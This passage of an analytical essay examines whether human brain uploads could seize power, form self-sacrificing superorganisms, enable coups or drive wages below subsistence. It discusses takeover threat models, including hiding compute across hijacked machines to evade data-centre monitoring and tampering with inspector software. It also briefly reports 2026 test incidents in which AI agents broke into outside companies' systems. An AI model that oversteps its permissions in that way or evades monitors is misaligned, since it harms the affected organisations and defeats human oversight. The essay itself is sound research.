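In Hanson's scenario, employers copy only a tiny, hand-picked group of humans. Caplan asks why they wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who would serve without complaint. He concludes that uploads selected this way would be too docile to pose a serious threat to humanity, even in the long run.

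This is a good objection. An employer who planned to buy a million copies of one accountant could afford to interview thousands of accountants first, and would have little reason to choose a difficult one. If Caplan is right, uploads would be safer because they are untypical.

But employers wouldn't choose every upload. A billionaire could upload himself without anyone screening him for humility. Some employers would also want traits that conflict with docility. An army needs soldiers who will kill, and a company may want an ambitious chief executive. Even workers chosen for their obedience might be hard to control. Hanson told another commenter to consider how much control shareholders really have over public companies. Caplan also suggests that owners might use pain to motivate uploads, since a worker who can't quit has to put up with it. That would give even placid workers a reason to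 rebel.

Docility also does not determine whom the uploads obey. A dictator has to worry that human soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd, but he would not have that worry if a million docile uploads controlled his weapons. Selecting for docility would therefore make uploads less likely to seize power for themselves, but make it more likely that a few humans use them to take power from everyone else. It would not help people who lose their jobs to uploads.

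### The power to act

Helen is fast, but she couldn't overthrow anyone from a locked server that the ministry can switch off. For that, an upload needs hardware to run on, connections to the outside world and usually allies or copies. Eckersley and Sandberg's *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) concludes that much of the risk depends on computer security. Uploads are comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing time, but if that time is easy to steal, an upload that wants a thousand copies of itself can make them without anyone's permission or money.

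Eckersley and Sandberg also think that uploads would be safer if they arrived sooner, because they would run on slower processors and so have a more gradual impact. They are less confident that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them would help. Early scanning would mean more uploads at the start, and a larger group would presumably be harder for any one person's copies to dominate.

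Speed matters in another way. Hanson hoped that uploads would leave human property alone, because they would rely on the same legal and financial systems. Caplan replied that even a small risk adds up when uploads live through millennia in a single human year. If each generation of uploads has a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing everything humans own, the chance that at least one of *n* generations does so is

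1 − 0.995ⁿ

For 100 generations, that is about 40 per cent. Caplan thinks this follows from Hanson's account, but he doesn't expect it to happen because he thinks uploads would be docile.

The result depends heavily on speed. At Helen's speed, with 25 years to a generation, there would be only four generations in a calendar year and a risk of about 2 per cent, though the risk would still reach 63 per cent over 50 years. The formula also assumes that every generation faces the same, independent risk. Real institutions may become more stable as they age, and uploads who never die might not have generations at all. Caplan chose the 0.5 per cent figure for illustration. Even so, if something did go wrong among fast uploads, humans would have very little time to respond.

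### Uploads compared with built AI

The strongest reason to prefer uploads to built AI is that people have long experience of predicting other people, whereas developers may not know what motives their training has produced in an AI. A newly uploaded person would get angry, lie and feel ashamed in familiar ways. This predictability would decrease as the person aged and disappear if someone heavily edited their mind.

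The contrast is less sharp than it was in Salamon's talk, because today's language models have learned about human values in detail from vast amounts of human writing, whether or not they act on those values. A faithful upload of a decent person would actually be kind to at least some people, but it would also inherit the fear of death and the wish for status. Dearnaley expects uploads to resent being treated as slaves or second-class citizens, as anyone would. A built AI needn't have any of these feelings, although it might still seek power or resist shutdown to complete its task.

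In August 2026, OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each published a report on how OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems during a test in July. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

These incidents are weak evidence about what uploads would want. The agents were built AI with no human past or family, and their behaviour probably came largely from training that rewarded them for completing tasks. A conscientious civil servant in the same test might have stopped to ask whether she was allowed to attack a real company. If anything, the incidents support Salamon's view that it is hard to give a built AI the right motives. They also show that digital agents can get past barriers that skilled engineers thought would hold. An upload with bad intentions might do the same, but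 the incidents don't indicate how many uploads would have bad intentions.

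## How copying could change values, coordination and conflict

Helen's values might drift because of her experiences. The values of uploads as a group could also change, even if no individual upload's values did, because some uploads made more copies of themselves than others.

### The uploads that copy themselves most

Hanson made this argument in 1994, starting with ordinary families. If children tend to inherit their parents' values, people who want many children will eventually make up most of the population. He mentioned the Hutterites, an American religious group that had averaged nine children per family for a century. This happens slowly among humans because children take many years to grow up and often reject their parents' beliefs. An upload could have an adult copy as soon as someone paid for the hardware, and the copy would start with exactly the same values.

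Suppose 1 per cent of uploads double their numbers every month and the other 99 per cent never copy themselves. After *n* months, the copiers' share of the population is

2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 99)

| Month | Copiers | Others | Copiers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 3 | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 6 | 64 | 99 | 39% |
| 7 | 128 | 99 | 56% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 99 | 98% |

The copiers become the majority in the seventh month. Making them rarer at the start doesn't delay this by much. If only one upload in a million wanted to copy itself, its descendants would become the majority in month 20. Even if the original 1 per cent grew by only a tenth each month, they would still become the majority in just over four years.

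The number of uploads grows 42-fold in the first year of the table, so someone has to build and power 42 times as many computers. Monthly doubling couldn't go on for long, but slower doubling would produce the same result later, in the seventh year if the copiers doubled annually.

Hanson expected that uploads who copied themselves just because they liked the idea would become numerous for a while and then lose out. Over many rounds of copying, selection would favour whatever values brought a lineage (an upload and all the copies descended from it) the highest long-term financial return. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with extreme or pliable values, because such people would be the most likely to repay a loan.

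Hanson predicted that a more relaxed view of deletion would spread among uploads, who would come to see losing a recent copy as not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party. They would stop having children, because copying an adult would be a better investment. They would also stop spending money on anything that didn't make them more productive. That would presumably include the money Helen sends to her husband and son, because a lineage that kept all its pay could afford more copies than hers.

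Feygin and colleagues believe that the first people uploaded will influence everyone who comes after. If Hanson is right, choosing those people carefully wouldn't help for long unless they also controlled who could make copies. But he thought the first uploads would matter enormously if computers were already very cheap when uploading began, because billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every job before anyone else could compete.

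Hanson's reasoning is sound if uploads differ in how much they want to copy themselves, copies inherit those differences and nobody stops the copying. This holds whether or not the uploads are conscious. But the argument doesn't show that the lineages that spread most would be hostile to humans. A lineage devoted to long-term profit would respect human property only as long as that was more profitable than seizing it. Much would depend on whether humans and their laws could still make theft unprofitable.

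### What competition could remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom described two ways a long period of such competition could go badly. In one, uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs that do it better, until the economy consists of efficient software with no conscious experience. In the other, minds stay conscious but do nothing except work, because those who spend time on jokes, music and friendship fall behind those who don't.

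Humans also evolved under competition, and they still tell jokes and play music, but Bostrom thought that many such activities may have survived because they impress other people. A man who dances well shows that he is healthy, for example. If minds could inspect one another directly, showing off might become a waste of time. *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), a blog post on the same worry, adds that cheerful workers may be more prone to fanciful thinking, and that anxious people fixated on avoiding mistakes might be the most productive in most jobs. Nobody knows whether this is true.

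Engineers probably couldn't change early uploads that much. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that brains will remain so poorly understood that engineers can make only a limited set of tweaks. Employers could then copy the most driven people they could find, but not create minds unlike any human's. Bostrom's unconscious economy would require much more redesign.

Uploads without humour or joy wouldn't necessarily have power over humans. But some people would accept rule by uploads because uploads carry on human values, and Bostrom's scenarios undermine that reason. Competition might also remove uploads' affection for biological humans.

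Bostrom concluded that, under some conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could prevent such outcomes. He uses the term "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making power at the top. That power could be a world government, a dictatorship or something else strong enough to set limits on everyone.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Copying could also change how well uploads act together. Carl Shulman argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that competition would favour superorganisms, which are groups of related uploads ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

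Suppose an uploaded tax inspector works best at ten in the morning after a good night's sleep, so her employer saves her in that state. For each short case, the employer runs a fresh copy for an hour, then deletes it and reuses the hardware for the next one. No copy works long enough to get tired or bored. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. For a longer job, the employer could have a copy read the file first, then save it again so that later copies start from that point.

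This works only if the copies accept deletion. Most people would object, but the employer needs only a few who wouldn't. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. The survey is weak evidence about superorganisms because, as Shulman concedes, it asked about surviving as one's own successor, whereas the inspector's copy would have to be content that a sibling carried on without it. Philosophers might also feel differently if they were about to be deleted themselves. Other uploads might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death.

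An employer that could delete copies freely could also experiment on them. It could train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, use the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Shulman expected most of these alterations to leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, but thought a few might make it more productive.

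Testers could produce uploads with trusted motives by putting copies through staged situations, such as offering a guard a bribe, and watching the software as it responded. A human guard who passes such a test may still take a bribe next year, but an employer could start an upload on every shift from the saved state that passed. The copies would agree to be deleted before experience could change their loyalties.

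Shulman thought these advantages could let superorganisms dominate an unregulated market. If competition had already pushed uploads' pay down to the cost of their hardware, even a modest gain in productivity would let a superorganism outbid other uploads for the computers they ran on. It would also depend less on patents, because its members could be trusted not to flood the market with copies of an improved worker. A country could ban superorganisms, but Shulman suggested that economies run by uploads might double in size every few weeks, so a country that allowed superorganisms could soon be much stronger than one that didn't.

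Hanson wrote in 1994 that uploads had no clear military implications beyond the dangers of any sudden change. He saw upload soldiers as another form of cheap labour, which has little bearing on whether attack is easier than defence. Shulman disagreed. In his example, two countries have weapons of mass destruction, and if either strikes first, it will destroy the other completely but lose 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. For ordinary people, attacking would mean a 90 per cent chance of death. A superorganism could regard the same losses as no worse than the routine deletion of its members, because it could replace the dead with copies run on new hardware built with the spoils. A population reduced to a tenth of its size needs fewer than four doublings to recover.

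The example assumes that the attacker keeps its saved copies and can build computers again after the war. The threat of retaliation that destroyed every chip factory and archive would still deter it. The example also leaves out biological humans, who have no backups. Any who lived in the aggressor's country would have strong reason to oppose the attack, because most of them would die in the war, but they might not be able to stop it if the superorganism controlled the weapons.

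Superorganisms would also weaken one of Hanson's reasons for not expecting uploads to rebel. He compared such an uprising to short people killing all the tall people, which doesn't happen partly because short people know another group could be next, and because they have tall friends. But a million copies with tested loyalties and a planned deletion date might have much less reason to fear one another. They also might not have friends outside the group if their commander restarted them every week.

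Shulman described a government that copied a few trusted people billions of times to staff its army, police and bureaucracy. Such a government could assign one police officer to each resident. He concluded that superorganisms would make a singleton easier to form. That would increase the risk that someone with terrible values would rule the world permanently, but reduce the risk of the endless competition that worried Bostrom.

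### Hanson's reply

In a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson granted that shared values make cooperation easier but argued that they are hard to maintain and often unnecessary. The parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a family do, and a small firm's employees share them more closely than a nation's citizens do. If sharing values were easy, he would expect to see more of it on large scales.

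He also thought that restarting everyone from one saved state would slow innovation. Copies assigned to different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into a single mind. An employer who kept only one version would have to choose the one that was best on average, which might be much worse at each job than a specialist. Evolution has already shaped people to work in loyal teams, and breeding uploads to be even more loyal might weaken other traits, such as mental agility.

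Hanson argued that property and contracts could provide most of the gains Shulman described. Before copying itself, an upload could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. The copy might accept this much as farmers once accepted that they might starve after a bad harvest. Uploads would need property rights anyway, to stop copies of other people from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules within a family of copies would cost little extra. Hanson concluded that upload organisations might be somewhat larger than today's, but he saw no reason to expect one to include a whole civilisation.

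Hanson's objections are strongest against Shulman's market argument. Restarting workers would erase what they had learned on the job, as with Helen. If contracts can provide most of the benefits of peak-state copying, superorganisms won't have an overwhelming advantage over ordinary companies, so the market alone seems unlikely to fill the world with them.

Hanson disputes only the claim that peak-state copies would need shared values, not that they would be productive. Testing copies for loyalty and reverting them to an earlier state could also still work for jobs that involve little learning, which may include guarding a building or firing at a target. Shulman's methods may therefore work well in the jobs that matter most for seizing power by force.

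Hanson's contracts also need someone to enforce them. A copy that agreed in the morning to be deleted at noon might change its mind just before then and flee. If uploads thought a hundred times faster than humans, human police would be far too slow to catch it. Shulman had already suggested that enforcement might require upload police, perhaps drawn from superorganisms because their values would be stable, so a world that relied on contracts could still have a superorganism as its police force.

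A superorganism could end human self-determination in one country just by controlling that country's army, even if it were smaller than a civilisation.

### Stolen computers and open code

In the cases so far, uploads have paid for their hardware or a government has provided it. Eckersley and Sandberg think uploads are more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing time is easy to steal. One of their scenarios is titled "The Attacker Always Wins", and a forum thread, *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, singles it out as disturbing.

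Such a world would be unstable. Lack of money would no longer slow the doubling shown in the table, and an upload might use its first stolen machines to run copies that broke into more. A country that feared losing its computers in the first hour of a war would also be tempted to strike first.

Thieves could steal uploads. Hanson warned that pirates who stole a single copy of an upload might secretly put millions of copies to work as tortured slaves. He thought uploads might prefer to live in physical bodies, with skulls rigged to destroy their contents if anyone broke in. Theft would also endanger humans, because someone who stole an upload of a skilled general or hacker could make as many copies as they had the computing power to run.

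Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour developing brain emulation in the open, with published methods and free software, provided that computers can be made secure. Outsiders could then look for flaws in the code, and no government could easily become the only one with uploads. If computers cannot be made secure, openness may be more dangerous, since it would give every thief a working copy of the tools. They suggest that secure computers may be possible, but if that turns out to be wrong, nobody can take back code that has already been published.

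Carboncopies sees no threat of large-scale violence from uploads. It says early development will be open source, and it expects a hostile upload to give itself away by using extraordinary amounts of power and buying suspicious quantities of hardware. It says such an upload could hide only in one of the few very large data centres, which people monitor constantly.

This argument is reasonable when applied to a lone upload in a rented warehouse. It's weaker for an upload that spreads across thousands of hijacked computers, because the upload doesn't need to buy hardware and its electricity use appears on other people's bills. The argument doesn't apply when the person responsible for monitoring the data centre is misusing it.

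### Quarrels, laws and treaties

Copies of one person may not get along. Suppose Helen makes a copy of herself and keeps her house, her job and her marriage. The copy remembers buying the house and loves the same husband, but has to start again with nothing. Hanson expected some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly. He also claimed that identical twins who live together differ more than those raised apart, and he thought a member of a million-copy family would try even harder to be different.

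Uploads might also be loyal to people who aren't their copies. In *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), Hanson predicts that they will identify more with a particular team than with their individual personalities. If a team contained copies of a lawyer, an engineer and a salesman, each might side with its teammates against other copies of itself. That would make it harder for all the copies of the lawyer to act together.

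Copies take time to diverge, though, and Shulman's method is designed to deny them that time. Uploads will probably quarrel like anyone else if they live ordinary lives, but they may never diverge enough to do so if someone restarts them every evening.

Laws could slow selection down. If each upload could make only one copy every ten years, the copiers in the table would need 70 years instead of seven months to become the majority. People might object to restricting reproduction, based on a norm that formed when having a child took nine months. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that current human norms won't always be appropriate for digital minds. Hanson also suggested holding every copy responsible for what any one of them does, which would give families a reason to watch their own members. Families could insure themselves against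 the fines.

A law against deleting uploads, even with their consent, would go further and make a superorganism almost impossible to run legally, and it could also protect the uploads. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) warn that AI developers could create unaligned systems that threaten humanity, or mistreat systems that merit moral consideration. If uploads are conscious, Shulman's methods could involve deceiving and killing people on an enormous scale, and might threaten humans as well. But the law would also reduce safety in some ways, because it would stop humans from erasing failed experiments or dangerous copies.

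Such laws work only where governments enforce them. Hanson thought that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay uploading until some country allowed it. He also feared that a delay would make the eventual change more sudden, because computers would be cheaper by then. The table applies to countries as well as to individuals. If a country with 1 per cent of the world's uploads let them double every month while every other country banned copying, it would have most of the world's uploads by the seventh month, as long as it could get the hardware.

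Superorganisms might help solve this problem. Shulman imagined two countries that don't trust each other but want to restrict a dangerous technology. Each contributes copies of its own trusted uploads to a joint team of inspectors. The team works inside an open-source program that both sides can check, and any member can warn the world if the others cheat. The team's messages are short and public, so nobody can use them to smuggle out coded secrets. The countries regularly restart the inspectors to make them forget any military secrets they saw.

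Digital inspectors would improve on existing arms control because, unlike human inspectors, they could offer to forget what they have seen. They would need to run on secure computers. If one side could secretly alter their program, it could make every inspector on the team report that all was well.

Shulman thought uploads could enforce a liberal democratic constitution in the same way. Police uploads that were reset each week to a state tested for respect for the law might never take bribes or help with a coup. But people who govern themselves must be able to change their constitution. Officers loyal to the text as it stood when they were saved might arrest anyone who tried to carry out a lawful amendment. The officers would have to be loyal to the procedure for changing the law, and someone would need to replace their saved state from time to time.

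### Copies under human command

Someone has to choose which saved state of a digital mind to copy, and that person could be a biological human. For example, a president who wanted to abolish elections could order technicians to test thousands of digital officers and copy the most obedient one.

A president whose soldiers were docile uploads would not have to worry that they might refuse an order, and regularly resetting them to an earlier saved state would make them less likely to change sides later. If a soldier shot protesters on Monday and felt ashamed, a copy with no memory of the shooting would replace that soldier by Tuesday, leaving no remorseful veteran to testify at a trial.

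A commenter on *A world of competing human emulations is a world I would actually want to live in* fears that people will do whatever they like to uploads on private servers without anyone finding out. The commenter argues that modern democracy is stable partly because its citizens could rise up, whereas uploads on a private server couldn't. The commenter is worried about the uploads, but biological citizens might also lose the power to rise up if a government's soldiers and officials were all obedient copies.

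Digital minds could make a president's takeover possible without wanting it, so evidence that uploads are kind or unambitious would give little reassurance. Outside control over the saved states used to make copies would help more. For example, the law could require an elected legislature and an independent court to approve each saved state, and allow both to inspect the servers. These checks would have to be in place before the copies took over the army, because afterwards the president could ignore them.

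A president might not stay in charge if copies of a digital mind control every weapon. The copies can overrule the president if they ever stop obeying, and tests can only cover situations that the testers thought of. For example, the testers might not consider what happens if the president dies and two rivals both claim to be the lawful successor, leaving the copies to decide which of them to obey.

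## Whether efficient digital workers would leave humans without leverage

If uploads do good work for less money than a human can live on, ordinary competition might leave humans with little bargaining power, even if no upload ever steals, rebels or serves a would-be dictator. Uploads would have this effect whether or not they were conscious, and so would built AI that could do the same jobs.

### The lawyer and her copies

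Hanson's 1994 argument about wages begins with an uploaded contract lawyer. Imagine that human contract lawyers earn $100 an hour, and that running the upload costs $2 an hour in hardware, energy and upkeep. An investor who lends her the price of a copy can expect quick repayment, because the copy earns $98 an hour more than it costs to run. Other investors notice and pay for more copies. If clients spend the same total on contracts however cheap contracts become, pay falls as the number of lawyers rises:

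| Contract lawyers at work | Pay per hour | Left after an upload's running costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100 | $98 |
| 2,000 | $50 | $48 |
| 10,000 | $10 | $8 |
| 50,000 | $2 | $0 |

Copying stops when an upload earns no more than it costs to run. A human lawyer who needs $15 an hour for food and rent has to quit between the second and third rows. Even a human who did three times as much work per hour as an upload would earn only $6 an hour at the end. There would then be fifty times as many contract lawyers as before, probably none of them human.

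Hanson's argument holds even if most uploads refuse to make copies for such low pay. It requires only a few who are willing, as long as they can't agree among themselves to hold out for more. Pay then falls to the least that any of them will accept, which could be somewhat above $2. In *The Age of Em*, he expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, so at most about $8 in this example. Faster uploads wouldn't change the result, because he assumes an upload running ten times as fast costs about ten times as much.

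The argument fails if uploads are expensive. One that cost $300 an hour to run would threaten few jobs, and nobody knows what the first ones will cost. Hanson also expected delays in replacing human workers. Janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early uploads would lack good bodies. Uploads would learn most jobs slowly at first, because people learn them by working alongside colleagues, and most colleagues would still be slow humans. Copies of one person might also think too much alike for creative work.

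Copies of an uploaded lawyer could keep their pay high by limiting their own numbers, but only until someone uploaded a rival lawyer. Governments could limit the numbers instead. In a 2006 debate with the bioethicist James Hughes about how society should respond to uploads, Hanson said upload pay could stay far above cost only if the vast majority of possible uploads never existed. He thought this would take population controls far harsher than China's at the time.

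### Hanson's growth model

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson applied similar reasoning to the whole economy. His simplest model starts with a standard equation for output:

Y = A LᵅKᵝMᵞ

Here L is labour, M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital (including factories and education), and A is the general level of technology. The exponents measure how much each input matters. Ordinary computers raise wages in this model because they make workers more productive. Hanson then sets L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines that can replace humans, including uploads.

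While computers are expensive, nobody buys machine workers, and human wages rise with output per person. Once machine workers are worth buying, investors keep buying them until an additional one earns no more than an additional ordinary computer. From then on, wages for all labour, including human labour, fall as computers get cheaper.

Growth speeds up at the same time. Before machines replace workers, the economy's steady growth rate is

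g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth rate of general technology, h is that of the human population and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed that technology improved by 1 per cent a year, that the population grew by 1.5 per cent and that computer prices halved every two years, which makes p about 0.35. The result is 4.3 per cent growth a year. When machines do the work, labour's weight of 0.25 moves from the slowly growing human population to the rapidly falling price of computers:

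g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − β − α − γ)

In Hanson's model, growth rises to 45 per cent a year, so output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Wages halve every two years, and he thought they might well fall below what a human needs to live on.

In a more realistic version, machines take over jobs gradually, starting with those where humans have the smallest advantage. Wages can rise for a long time before they fall, so today's wages are weak evidence about later wages. Under one set of assumptions, machines go from doing a quarter of all types of job to three-quarters in four years.

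Hanson's later estimate in *The Age of Em* is much more extreme. He expects the economy to double every few weeks. He bases this on how quickly factories can produce their own mass in new equipment, and on how much growth sped up when people moved from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. In their exchange on Econlib, Caplan called this Hanson's "single craziest claim". He argued that zoning laws, natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would get in the way, and put the chance of monthly doubling at no more than one in a million, even if uploads existed. Hanson answered that someone could have said the same before farming or industry.

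Caplan's one-in-a-million estimate is far too confident, but he is right to be sceptical. Hanson's earlier paper cited his own projection, with wide uncertainty, that the world economy would start doubling every year or two around 2025, and growth has come nowhere near that rate.

The wage argument doesn't require such fast growth, but Hanson's hope that humans could live well on their investments does depend on growth. Bottlenecks would slow the production of uploads, giving human workers more time, but they would also slow the growth of the capital that was supposed to replace those workers' wages.

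### Comparative advantage and the draft horse

Some economists reply that humans would always have a comparative advantage in some task, meaning that they would give up less other work to do it than an upload would. Suppose that in an hour an upload can draft ten contracts or answer twenty letters, while a human can draft one contract or answer four letters. The upload is faster at both, but it gives up half a contract for each letter it answers, while the human gives up only a quarter. The human should therefore answer letters and leave the contracts to the upload.

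The human therefore has a job, but it pays badly. If the upload costs $2 an hour to run, it can answer a letter for ten cents, and clients won't pay a human more than that. At four letters an hour, the human earns 40 cents an hour.

Textbooks often illustrate comparative advantage with a lawyer who types faster than her secretary but hires him anyway because her time is limited. An uploaded lawyer could have a copy do the typing. Trade can pay the less capable side well when the more capable side's time is scarce, and copying removes that scarcity. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025), an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, makes the general point that comparative advantage shows that both sides gain from trade, but not that humans gain enough to buy food.

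Hanson mentions horses as a precedent. New technology first made horses more useful, for example by giving them carriages to pull, but cars later replaced them. A horse in 1960 could still pull a plough, but a farmer with a tractor had little reason to pay for its oats. The example shows that a worker's upkeep can exceed the value of its work.

The comparison is less informative about what would happen to humans after that. Horses never owned land or shares in car companies, they couldn't vote, and their owners decided how many to breed. Humans could live off their property or public support for as long as they kept either.

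### Pay when machines can do every job

Economists have recently studied what wages would do if developers built artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which in this work means machines able to do every human job. Most of the reasoning applies to uploads as well. Barnett uses an equation like Hanson's, but with land, W, as one of the inputs:

Y = A LᵃKᵇWᶜ

Suppose output follows a Cobb-Douglas function with exponents of 0.6 for labour (a), 0.3 for capital (b) and 0.1 for land (c). If digital workers multiply the labour force by a thousand and nothing else changes, pay falls by 94 per cent. If factories, roads and other capital also grow a thousandfold, pay falls by only half, because the supply of land is fixed. Technology that doubled productivity (A) would offset that remaining fall.

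Barnett finds it plausible that technology will improve fast enough to keep wages up for many years, because digital researchers would speed up invention. He doesn't think such rapid progress can last, since even 1 per cent productivity growth a year would, over 30,000 years, multiply productivity by more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, scarce land and energy will pull wages down towards the cost of running a machine, which could be less than the cost of feeding a human. He guesses there is a one in three chance of wages falling below human subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. He adds that people could still live on dividends, welfare or charity.

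In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, is more optimistic about wages. He calls work "bottleneck" if it has to expand for the economy to keep growing, as energy production does, and "supplementary" if it doesn't, as with hospitality or literature. In his account, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside humans, but may leave some supplementary work to people. Fortune (2026) summarized this more bluntly, saying that most jobs aren't important enough to be worth automating.

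In Restrepo's model, a person doing work that machines also do earns the value of the computing power needed to replace them. If replacing an hour of their work takes a million units of computing, they earn what those units are worth for that hour. Someone whose job hasn't been automated earns less than it would cost to automate it, since otherwise an employer would do so. Average wages in the model are higher than before AGI.

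But labour's share of income falls towards zero, because computing power can keep growing faster than the human workforce. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of today's computers, so human labour would still dominate if AGI arrived tomorrow. At the long-run limit he cites, 10⁵⁴ operations a second, human brains would provide less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the total capacity.

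Restrepo and Hanson disagree about wages mainly because they make different assumptions about what stays scarce. Restrepo takes the growth of computing capacity as given and assumes output rises in proportion to it, so the computing power a worker saves never loses its value. Hanson lets investors buy more machines as prices fall and assumes each extra machine adds less than the one before. Land has a similar effect in Barnett's argument. If land, energy or anything else essential can't grow along with the machines, Restrepo's result is too optimistic. Restrepo and Hanson reach the same conclusion about labour's share, at least when machines can do everything.

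### Work that people want from people

Customers might insist on a human even when a machine could do the job. The Niskanen Center notes that yoga tapes haven't replaced yoga instructors and seem to have increased demand for instructors. Hanson also considered this possibility, and found that if jobs reserved for humans keep labour's weight in his equation at 0.05 instead of letting it drop to zero, output doubles every 27 months. On his figures, human wages would first fall by four-fifths, then grow along with output, recovering in about five and a half years and continuing to rise after that.

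This is the most plausible way for wages to stay high, but it requires customers who can pay. Uploads living on subsistence wages couldn't afford a human waiter, and those that run much faster than humans would find the service too slow. The customers would mostly be other humans, so demand would depend on how rich humans remained.

Restrepo doubts that people value the human touch as much as they claim. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor because it lacked that touch, and surely most wouldn't. But patients mainly want to get well, whereas concertgoers may want to see a person play. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, treats full employment in jobs that depend on the human touch (the "relational sector") as one possible future and a collapse in labour's share of income (now about 60 per cent)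 as another.

Some of these jobs could leave people dependent even if they paid well. According to Gizmodo, Hanson has predicted that human servants could become status symbols among the rich. A butler kept for show would be in much the same position as Pettit's worker who can be fired at will.

### Richer, but with less to withhold

Higher income doesn't necessarily give people leverage, which is the power to get something by withholding what others need. In the winter of 1973–74, British coal miners cut the supply of fuel so far that the government put industry on a three-day week, called an early election and lost power. A strike by yoga instructors wouldn't have that effect, even if they were highly paid. Restrepo's distinction between bottleneck work and other work explains the difference. If machines can do all the bottleneck work, humans could earn more than they do today and still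 be unable to stop the economy by striking.

Humans might also live on income from capital. In Hanson's model, they get richer very quickly if they keep a constant fraction of the world's capital, even while wages collapse. But their fraction may shrink. Suppose that humans receive all the income at the start, and that total output then doubles every 18 months while human income doubles every three years, because humans spend much of what they earn and uploads reinvest nearly everything. The human share of income would then halve every three years, even as human income grew.

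| Years | World output | Human income | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| 15 | 1,024 | 32 | 3% |

After 15 years, humans as a group have 32 times their original income, but they control the use of only 3 per cent of what the economy produces. If they stopped buying anything, most businesses would hardly be affected. In 1994 Hanson told readers who didn't want to be copied many times to expect a "rich but marginalized lineage".

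Caplan objected to the word "marginalized". On Econlib (2016), he asked readers to imagine that foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90 per cent of the industrial world's assets. They would be few and would never run a company, but they would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge". He later compared humans in Hanson's scenario to General Motors' majority shareholders, who don't need to assemble cars to control the company.

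This is right as long as humans are majority shareholders. In the table, they would lose that position after three years. Most individual humans also aren't majority shareholders of anything. Hughes told Hanson that he owned mutual funds and might gain from a boom, but still felt that unaccountable elites controlled his political institutions.

Many people own almost nothing. A 25-year-old nurse with $5,000 in savings, for example, has forty years of future wages as her main asset. If uploads with robotic bodies can do her job, that asset loses most of its value. Her savings would grow to $80,000 in six years if they kept pace with the economy Hanson described, but she would have to spend them on rent long before then. Hanson advised people to diversify in advance, for instance by exchanging part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. He admitted that many might not, and might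 then demand that politicians rescue them. He preferred a tax on uploads to a ban, but if each copy is counted separately, that would be a tax on the poor for the benefit of the relatively rich. Hughes preferred a guaranteed basic income. Either policy would keep the nurse fed, but her income would depend on a government that no longer needed her work.

### Owners who contribute nothing

*Life after work*, published by Mechanize, a company with a commercial interest in automation, presents humans as a tiny, very wealthy elite supported by a huge AI workforce. This assumes that humans' property is secure, but digital workers might staff the courts and police that protect it. On Econlib, Caplan described humans in Hanson's upload scenario as "true rentiers" who would contribute nothing to the economy. Uploads who seized their property would lose no labour. Hanson called a comfortable retirement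 for humans only a "reasonable hope". He expected the age of uploads to last a year or two, and said he could say little about what would follow.

Property could also lose its importance without anyone taking it. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares humans to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned nearly all the capital and controlled politics, but industry then created new fortunes that mostly went to other people. Many of the aristocrats' descendants stayed rich but no longer ran the country.

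The comparison with aristocrats is useful but inconclusive. They fell behind partly because their money was in land, and one who had put everything into railways might have kept up. Humans could own stock in the new economy from the start, but to keep their share of the economy they would have to reinvest as much as the most single-minded lineages of uploads, which would leave them little to enjoy.

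### Why governments need people

People who lose economic power could also lose political power, because governments depend on their citizens. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people both because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people to function. A state needs workers, taxpayers, soldiers who will fight, and citizens who mostly obey the law without being forced to. Kulveit and colleagues think these needs helped persuade governments to build schools and extend political rights.

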